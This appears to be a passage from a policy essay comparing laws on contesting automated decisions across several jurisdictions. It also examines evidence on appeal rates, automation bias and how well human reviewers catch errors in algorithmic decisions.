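Convention 108 is the Council of Europe's data-protection treaty, which countries outside Europe can also join. Its modernised version, Convention 108+, gives people a right not to be subject to a significant, solely automated decision "without having [their] views taken into consideration". This is close to the European Commission's original concern in 1990 that people should take part in decisions about them. A state can satisfy the requirement without having a human make the decision, as long as a person, or perhaps a machine, considers the views of whoever is affected. The right doesn't apply where a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to take effect and did not have them by the end of 2025.

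Article 20 of Brazil's data-protection law, as Congress passed it in 2018, let people ask for a review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions that affect their interests. The president removed those words by decree before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the guarantee in 2019, but the next president vetoed it, partly because of the burden on start-ups and on lenders' credit analysis. Brazilians can still ask for a review and for the criteria behind a decision, but a bank may be able to meet its duty by running software over the same file again, even if the file contains errors.

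Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her rights and interests, and can refuse to have it made by automated means alone. The article also forbids unreasonable differences in price and other terms of trade. A right to refuse differs from a right to contest because it changes how the decision is made but doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer the person's argument. It's also hard to use when she learns of the decision only after it takes effect, such as when her payments stop.

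In Quebec, section 12.1 of the private-sector privacy act applies to every decision that a business bases exclusively on automated processing, even a minor one. The business must tell the person that the decision was automated no later than when it announces the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her what information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. She can have wrong information corrected and submit observations to an employee able to review the decision, but Quebec does not require the employee to change a wrong decision. These rules would especially help the loan applicant whose file wrongly shows two missed payments, since she would see both her data and why it mattered.

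California's rules apply to businesses above a certain size that use technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. They don't cover public benefits agencies. A business generally has to let people opt out of the technology unless it offers an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. The business can therefore choose whether to involve a human before the decision or after it. Offering an appeal will usually be cheaper if most customers never use it. For some decisions about hiring, pay and the allocation of work, a business doesn't have to offer either option if it shows that its system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Businesses that already use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027.

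| Law | Trigger | Right to contest | Who reviews | Duty to reverse | Rule on the level of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Yes | A person acting for the controller | None stated | None |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Articles 10–11 | Decision that an automated system takes or supports; only a human may suspend or terminate | Yes, with a reply in two weeks | The platform | Yes, if the decision infringes rights: correct it or compensate | None, but collective agreements may add rules |
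| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | High-risk AI system; for an explanation, also a significant harmful effect | No, only an explanation | Nobody at the person's request | None | None |
| Convention 108+, Article 9 | Significant, solely automated decision | Right to have one's views considered | Not specified | None stated | None |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects the person's interests | Right to ask for a review | A person or software | None stated | None |
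| China, Article 24 | Solely automated decision with a major effect | No, but a right to refuse and to an explanation | Not specified | None stated | None |
| Quebec, section 12.1 | Any exclusively automated decision by a business | Right to submit observations | An employee able to review the decision | Correction of data only | None |
| California's rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a business's significant decisions | An opt-out or an appeal, with exceptions | In an appeal, a human who can overturn the decision | None stated | None |

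### Why so few rules on who should decide

Most of these laws let people respond to a decision, but under all of them the organisation that made the decision is the first to consider the response. Anyone who wants an independent review must go to a court, tribunal or regulator under other rules. Lawmakers may have assumed that such rules exist. That is reasonable for public benefits, where many countries have tribunals, but less reasonable for rejected job applicants, who often have nowhere else to go.

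Express duties to reverse a decision are much rarer. Outside the Platform Work Directive, these laws mostly let the reviewer decide whether to reverse it, and leave lost income to the general law on compensation. One explanation is that data-protection law developed around records, and restoring a person's position is often a less well-defined task than correcting a record.

Subsidiarity hardly appears in these rules. The Platform Work Directive comes nearest to it. The directive lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers, and lets unions and employers agree more specific rules on explanations, oversight and review. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change an automated system. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay for an expert to help the representatives, as long as the cost is proportionate. Unions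 are the kind of association that Pius XI wanted states to support, and the directive gives them some influence over how the software affects their members. But decisions about a courier stay with the platform instead of moving to somebody closer to him.

Some of the changes in Britain centralise authority. Article 22D lets a minister decide for the whole country what counts as human involvement, and the Joint Committee wants one national regulator for AI. There are good reasons for both, since a claimant's protection shouldn't depend on how her town interprets the word "meaningful". Subsidiarity allows national standards, provided that towns still make the decisions they are competent to make.

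None of these laws protects that proviso. They impose duties on whoever makes the decision but don't regulate who should make it. If a ministry took over benefit decisions from 300 towns, it would take on the duties too. Residents who objected would have to rely on a constitution or a law on local government.

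## Whether appeals and human review correct errors

Most laws on automated decisions rely on someone to complain about a mistake and on a reviewer to recognise it. Official figures show how often people complain and win, but rarely how many mistakes go uncorrected. Experiments show how a machine's recommendation affects the person who checks it.

### Who complains

Some of the best figures come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's own cover under Medicare, which mainly serves older people. These plans often require approval before treatment. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research group KFF, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Only 11.5% of the denials were appealed, but insurers changed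 their decision in 80.7% of those appeals. They therefore changed about 9 of every 100 denials on appeal.

Appeals are much rarer when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment that a patient has already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance website. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their own networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of the denials, about 3 in every 1,000. Insurers upheld roughly two-thirds of the denials that customers appealed. Many people may not know they can also appeal to someone other than their insurer. In a 2023 survey, 51% of people weren't sure whether they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 9% thought they didn't.

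Medicare Advantage insurers are not necessarily more careless than insurers on HealthCare.gov, even though they lose four appeals in five and the HealthCare.gov insurers lose one in three. KFF notes that a denied request may simply have lacked a document. In that case, the insurer may have decided reasonably on an incomplete file, as a benefits agency might before it sees a claimant's letter about her insurance payout.

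Online platforms publish figures on far more appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to handle complaints about these decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had challenged 165 million decisions and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Losing a post usually matters less than losing a benefit, though a suspended account can cost someone an income.

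*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that tabulates the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, finds that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok and 9.6% at YouTube. YouTube's rate may be lower because it makes fewer mistakes, reviews complaints more strictly or receives more ones without merit. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions in six months for "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which might discourage some people with good cases.

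Users who lose can take the dispute to an independent body. Few do, but these bodies decided 85.5% of such cases against the platform in the same half-year. However, a body can decide against a platform without examining the content. Appeals Centre Europe is one such body, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions it made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. Where it could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

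### How many of these decisions were automated

None of these overturn rates is specific to automated decisions. KFF mentions that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the government data doesn't show which denials involved it. The Commission's complaint figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones either.

Platforms have to say how they made each decision. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 43% of the 3.8 billion moderation decisions in its latest six-month count as fully automated. But *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares this database with the platforms' periodic reports and finds that platforms fill in the forms differently. TikTok labels 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram label none that way, although their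 own reports describe extensive automated moderation. X labels nearly all of its decisions as manual and reports making them on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues find implausible.

TikTok is therefore the best available case, but its numbers are hard to reconcile. It reported 258.7 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the second half of 2025, and said that 97.6% of the content its automated systems flagged broke the rules. If that rate held for all the actions, about 6.2 million were wrong. Yet TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same period, even though many people with good cases presumably never complained. Some complaints may have concerned posts that TikTok left up, and the reversals include partial ones. The checks behind the 97.6% figure may also miss mistakes that users notice.

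### From overturn rates to error rates

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications, 800 of them wrongly. Of the wrongly refused applicants, 80 (10%) appeal, as do 92 (1%) of the 9,200 rightly refused. Reviewers overturn 70% of the wrong refusals that are appealed and none of the right ones, so 56 of the 172 appeals succeed.

The agency's error rate is 8%, and appeals have corrected only 7% of those errors, leaving the other 744 people with wrong decisions. Because a third of appeals succeed, a newspaper might mistakenly report that the agency gets a third of its decisions wrong, and the agency might reply, also mistakenly, that its appeals system works well.

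Let w be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, b the share of rightly refused people who appeal, and r the share of wrong refusals that reviewers recognise. If reviewers never overturn a correct refusal, then:

overturn rate = war / (wa + (1 − w)b)

share of errors corrected = ar

The overturn rate mixes four unknown quantities, so very different agencies can have the same one:

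| | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Successful appeals | Overturn rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency above | 800 | 172 | 56 | 33% | 7% |
| An agency with many more errors, whose victims rarely appeal | 4,000 | 172 | 56 | 33% | 1.4% |
| The first agency, after it makes appealing easier | 800 | 516 | 168 | 33% | 21% |

In the last row, three times as many people in each group appeal. The agency corrects three times as many errors, but its overturn rate stays the same.

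Successful appeals give a minimum for how many decisions were wrong. If the 56 successful applicants were right, at least 56 refusals were wrong. If every reversal of a Medicare Advantage denial corrected a real mistake, at least 9% of denials were mistaken. Nobody can calculate a maximum from appeals, because they don't cover the decisions that nobody challenged.

Better reviewers would help less here than more appeals would. If reviewers recognised every wrong refusal that was appealed, the agency would correct 80 errors instead of 56. If 30% of the people wrongly refused appealed, as in the last row, the existing reviewers would correct 168.

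### Reviewers who see the machine's answer

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise 70% of wrong refusals, but this depends on whether they judge cases for themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that promising a human check gives agencies an excuse to adopt bad algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight worked before they used it.

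Part of the problem is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The threshold that mattered was 25%. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, so the switches made their answers slightly worse overall. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

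The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all 560 assessments. But in many of those assessments, the experts could not have made this mistake, because the AI was right or agreed with them. They must have switched at a higher rate when the AI wrongly contradicted them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. Participants made an identification on their own and then saw a recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, 9.0% of the West Point sample and 3.9% of the public sample switched to it. The experiment measured only how often people followed bad advice, so it missed cases in which they overlooked a problem because the machine hadn't flagged it. A caseworker is more likely to make that second mistake when a fraud model misses something in the file.

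Judges seem less deferential. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that judges often override recommendations. Some judges outperform the algorithm, but race also predicts when judges depart from its advice on sentencing, with black defendants receiving longer sentences. Laboratory participants who received an algorithm's advice predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. The evidence is weak because more than half of the studies in one assessment had a serious risk of bias.

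Like Huq's evidence on overrides, these experiments apply more to a caseworker who confirms a machine's decisions than to a reviewer who receives new facts on appeal, because the pathologists had only the same image as the AI.

### Overseers and a discriminatory machine

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants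 who had done well.

About a third of the professionals chose without AI recommendations. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

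The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Without an AI, they somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference but not their bias over nationality. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italians.

Yet even when the AI clearly graded one applicant higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. People can often reject a machine's advice and still be swayed by it in their decisions as a group. An agency therefore can't prove that its caseworkers are independent by showing that they often overrule the score.

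Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that oversight also failed because they saw their job as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker whose agency wants fewer payments might likewise notice that a model is unfair and assume it is doing what her managers want.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), by contrast, found that recruiters improved on the gender fairness of an AI's lists of job candidates. The lists alone scored at most 0.699 on its fairness measure, where higher is better. The score rose to 0.791 when recruiters selected from the lists, and recruiters who searched by hand without them reached 0.813. The results were fairest when recruiters looked at the AI's list and then searched for more candidates themselves. Perhaps the freedom to search explains why the findings differ, since the professionals in the Joint Research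 Centre's experiment could only choose between two people.

### What people value in a hearing

People may want a hearing even when it corrects few errors. In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's experiments on "robot court", people saw AI judges as less fair than human judges, but the gap narrowed when there was a hearing or when the AI's decisions were easier to understand. People seem to distrust a machine's decision partly because they miss the chance to speak and to follow the reasoning, and an agency can offer both whether or not a human decides.

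Winning an appeal doesn't satisfy people if the platform doesn't act on the decision. Appeals Centre Europe hears every week from frustrated users, many of whom have won by default. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, so a user can win an appeal against a suspension and still not get the account back. The centre doesn't consistently learn whether platforms have carried out its decisions.

### Reviews that work better

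One mistaken assumption that organisations make, according to the EDPS paper on human oversight, is that reviewers with formal authority can use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared questions from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check debts, but their targets rewarded the number of notices they sent.

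Reviewers need time and protection from penalties as well as the case file. Explaining the score to them is a less reliable way to help. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with the help of software. When a wrong recommendation came with a simple, readable explanation, they chose worse treatments.

Hiding the score until reviewers have recorded their own judgment may not be enough to keep them independent. The pathologists and the West Point participants judged first, and some still gave up correct answers. An agency could also keep the first judgment and send the case to a second reviewer if that judgment differs from the score.

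Ideally, the second reviewer should see neither the automated system's answer nor the first reviewer's. If two reviewers each recognise 70% of wrong refusals, make their mistakes independently, and can each overturn a refusal alone, together they recognise 91%. However, they also overturn more correct refusals. If each overturns 5% of these, together they overturn almost 10%. The gain in recognising wrong refusals is smaller if both reviewers have had the same training.

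None of this shows how good the reviewers are. A benefits agency could test them by slipping invented files with known errors among the real ones. If they caught 14 of 20, the agency would have a rough estimate of 70% for r. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of bags and screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance. Such feedback seems necessary because people don't learn from experience alone. The Parliament Magazine describes an earlier experiment in which participants kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

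Planted test files can only show whether reviewers catch errors with a known answer, such as someone else's missed payments in an applicant's record. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that one can't call a decision biased without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Test files can't show whether a reviewer correctly recognises an unjust rule, because people disagree about which rules are unjust.

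### Checking decisions that nobody challenged

To find the other errors, an agency has to examine refusals that were not appealed. In the example, 720 of these 9,828 refusals are wrong. Suppose reviewers study a random 500. About 37 will be wrong, and reviewers who recognise 70% of errors will find about 26. The agency knows from its test files that reviewers miss some errors, so it divides 26 by 0.7, scales the result up from 500 cases to 9,828, and estimates about 730 errors. Chance could easily make this estimate a few hundred too high or too low, but the agency would still know that most of its errors never reach an appeal.

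Random checks are an inefficient way to help individuals. If a review takes an hour, the 172 appeals correct one error for every three hours of work, and the random checks correct one for every 19. Appeals are more efficient because people know things about their own cases. The checks are useful mainly when they reveal a pattern. If 10 of the 26 errors they found involve insurance payouts, the same mistake probably accounts for about 280 of the 720 errors, and the agency can search its records for the rest.

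The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect and leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. It suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and including different groups in the sample. An agency that does this should still pick some cases at random, because it may otherwise miss wrong decisions that its model made with high confidence.

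### Consequences for the reasons behind the principles

If the point of contestability is to correct errors, a right to appeal is not enough by itself. An agency that cares about the 800 wrongly refused applicants should spend some of its money on finding the 720 who did not appeal, and should treat each successful appeal as a reason to look for similar cases. It can also use the same planted files to test whether human reviewers or an AI recognise more errors.

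A low appeal rate may be less troubling to someone who fears arbitrary power, because the power to challenge decisions can restrain an agency even if few people use it. But people have to know they can challenge a decision, and many American patients don't. The agency must also face a consequence for ignoring a challenge. Appeals Centre Europe was entitled to review more than 5,000 account suspensions but received the content it needed in fewer than 150, so platforms could avoid its scrutiny in most cases by sending nothing.

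A hearing before an AI may satisfy people who want fair procedure. Those who believe that only humans should make some judgments are harder to satisfy, because the Joint Research Centre's results suggest that an AI's recommendations can influence the decision even when a human judges the case. This is a further reason to hide the AI's score from officials until they have reached their own view.

The evidence on reversibility is mostly about delay. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, and KFF warns that patients who win may have waited for treatment they needed. Even where the overturn rate is high, winning an appeal may not undo the harm to a patient whose illness got worse during it.

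The evidence for subsidiarity is mixed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, Germans said they preferred German applicants and Italians said they preferred Italian ones, so a reviewer close to one applicant may be unfair to another. But the Polish advisers met the job seekers in person and could have learned information the software didn't have. They worked at the right level to correct its mistakes, but in some offices their managers didn't allow them to.
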